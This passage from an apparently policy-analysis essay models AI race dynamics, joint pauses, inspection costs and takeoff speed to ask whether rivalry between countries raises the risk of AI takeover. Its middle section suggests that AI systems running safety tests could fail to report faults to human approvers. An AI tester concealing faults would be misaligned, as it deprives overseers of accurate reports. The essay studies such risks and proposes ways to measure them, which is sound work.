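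Inspections can make up for this only up to a point. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. With less time to respond, reaching 32 per cent takes more inspection. After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the necessary inspections then cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspections would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

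The payoffs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what might happen before any agreement exists. If the follower stays six months behind but relies more on its own research and less on the leader's ideas, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 8 and then to 2.5. If it uses only its own research, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. Two governments that spent several years establishing that rivalry is dangerous might no longer be able to act on that finding.

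Whether rivalry raises or lowers risk can also change during takeoff. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a one-month pause near the start of an 18-month takeoff reduces risk. The benefit of pausing then shrinks, and from month 15.9 a pause adds risk because the existing AI model is already dangerous and new knowledge can reduce little of the danger still to come. If rivalry mattered mainly because it prevented pauses, it would raise risk for almost 16 months and lower it for the last two. Advice based on a careful study of the first year would then be wrong for the period when most of the danger is concentrated.

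Finally, most of the indicators record what people do, such as how long they test a model or which strikes they approve, and human conduct may stop mattering. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI has made Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, with wide uncertainty, and notes that staff informally report a factor of 12. The overall pace of progress has only roughly doubled, because experiments still need computing power. But if the tenfold estimate is right, researchers could do what used to be 20 months of work during a two-month study of their habits.

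Once AI systems run the tests and summarise the results for whoever approves the release, the number of days that human testers get is a poor measure of the danger. It could stay at 30 for years while the people involved lost any real ability to find a fault. Investigators would then need to measure what the AI systems do, for instance by counting how many planted faults an AI tester reports.

### If takeoff is slow

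One reply is that takeoff will be slow enough to collect better evidence, and some evidence supports this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, as extrapolated from METR's trend, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

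Models are also weaker on tasks where there is no automatic way to check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

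There is also evidence for a fast takeoff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the assessors saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Cotra's simple extrapolation from the same assessment reaches superintelligence within a year. Both sides could be partly right. Much of AI research is programming, so models could speed up their own development a great deal while remaining mediocre at other office work.

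At Naam's ratio of 33, AI performance on real work would be about 18 months behind the extrapolation if both grew at METR's rate. Naam finds that performance on real work is improving more slowly than that, so the delay could be considerably longer. A longer delay would leave time for several annual readings but few three-year experiments.

A slow takeoff would not extend every deadline. In Gan's model, the length of takeoff hardly affects how long a joint pause can last, which depends mainly on how fast chips accumulate and what inspections cost. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the longest possible pause in the model would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9.

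A government must also decide before it knows how fast takeoff will be. Suppose it gives even odds to waiting losing 2 per cent a month or 20 per cent a month. With the original gains of 2.2 and 2.8 points, the longest worthwhile wait is just over two months, compared with almost a year if the government were sure of the slower rate. The possibility of a slow takeoff therefore gives it good reason to keep collecting evidence, but little reason to delay a decision until that evidence arrives.

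### Policies that help either way

Governments need not wait to learn whether rivalry raises or lowers takeover risk before adopting a policy that would reduce the risk either way. Joint safety research is a good candidate. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, adding a verified promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader lowers the risk during the pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The promise also makes the agreement worth more to both sides and allows it to last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

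*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden work. It points out that researchers need computing power to try out ideas, and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore measure the use of computing power and watch a small group of people. Automated research would make watching those people less effective, so inspection methods are worth developing early. If rivalry turned out to lower the risk, governments would have less use for a treaty, but they would have lost little more than the research budget.

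Protecting research ideas from theft also lowers the risk in Gan's model. If the follower picked up the leader's ideas at half the usual rate, it would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a paused leader. The combined risk from both countries would fall from 29 to 18 per cent, but more than half of this reduction depends on the leader using the extra time for a longer pause.

Whether other safe-sounding rules reduce risk depends on what the rival does. A monthly limit on risk would lower the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent, but if a rival is also racing, it would raise the combined risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader late in takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones. Fixing the shares of computing power at 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety would cut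 the combined risk to 41 per cent, because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. These results rest on the large assumption that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both.

A government that adopted policies that help either way would still have to decide whether to sell chips to its rival or seek a general easing of tensions, but those policies can reduce what it loses by waiting. If they cut the monthly loss from 10 to 5 per cent, the longest worthwhile wait in the original example would rise from 2.3 months to 4.7.

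### Faster ways to learn

Conditional forecasts could provide an estimate within days. Researchers would ask forecasters how many days outside evaluators will get with OpenAI's next major model if the trade truce between the US and China collapses, and how many if it holds. Even if forecasters overestimate both numbers, the ratio between them may be accurate. For example, forecasts of 10 and 14 days have the same ratio as true figures of 5 and 7.

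Such a difference need not be an effect of rivalry. Forecasters may think the truce would collapse because of an alarming AI breakthrough, and the breakthrough might change how long companies test. It would be better to ask about an event unrelated to AI, such as a court ruling on tariffs. Researchers also see only one of the two outcomes, so they need many such questions to judge how accurate a group of forecasters is. They can score forecasts about testing periods within months, but they can't score forecasts about takeover in time to use them.

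Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes rivalry for some groups and not others, provide stronger evidence. The tightening of US chip controls in November 2026 and the sale of H200 chips are possible cases. Smaller effects would take longer to detect. Suppose testing periods usually vary by about 10 days from one release to the next. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cut of seven days, researchers would need more than 30 releases that the event affected and as many that it did not. At 20 usable releases a year, that would take over three years. Detecting a cut of 20 days would take only five or six releases in each group, which might be available within months.

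Researchers can save time by preparing before a Chinese breakthrough happens. If they have already chosen which releases to compare and arranged for companies to share testing dates, they could report a large effect soon after the last of those releases. Otherwise, they might spend the first few months after the breakthrough asking for the records.
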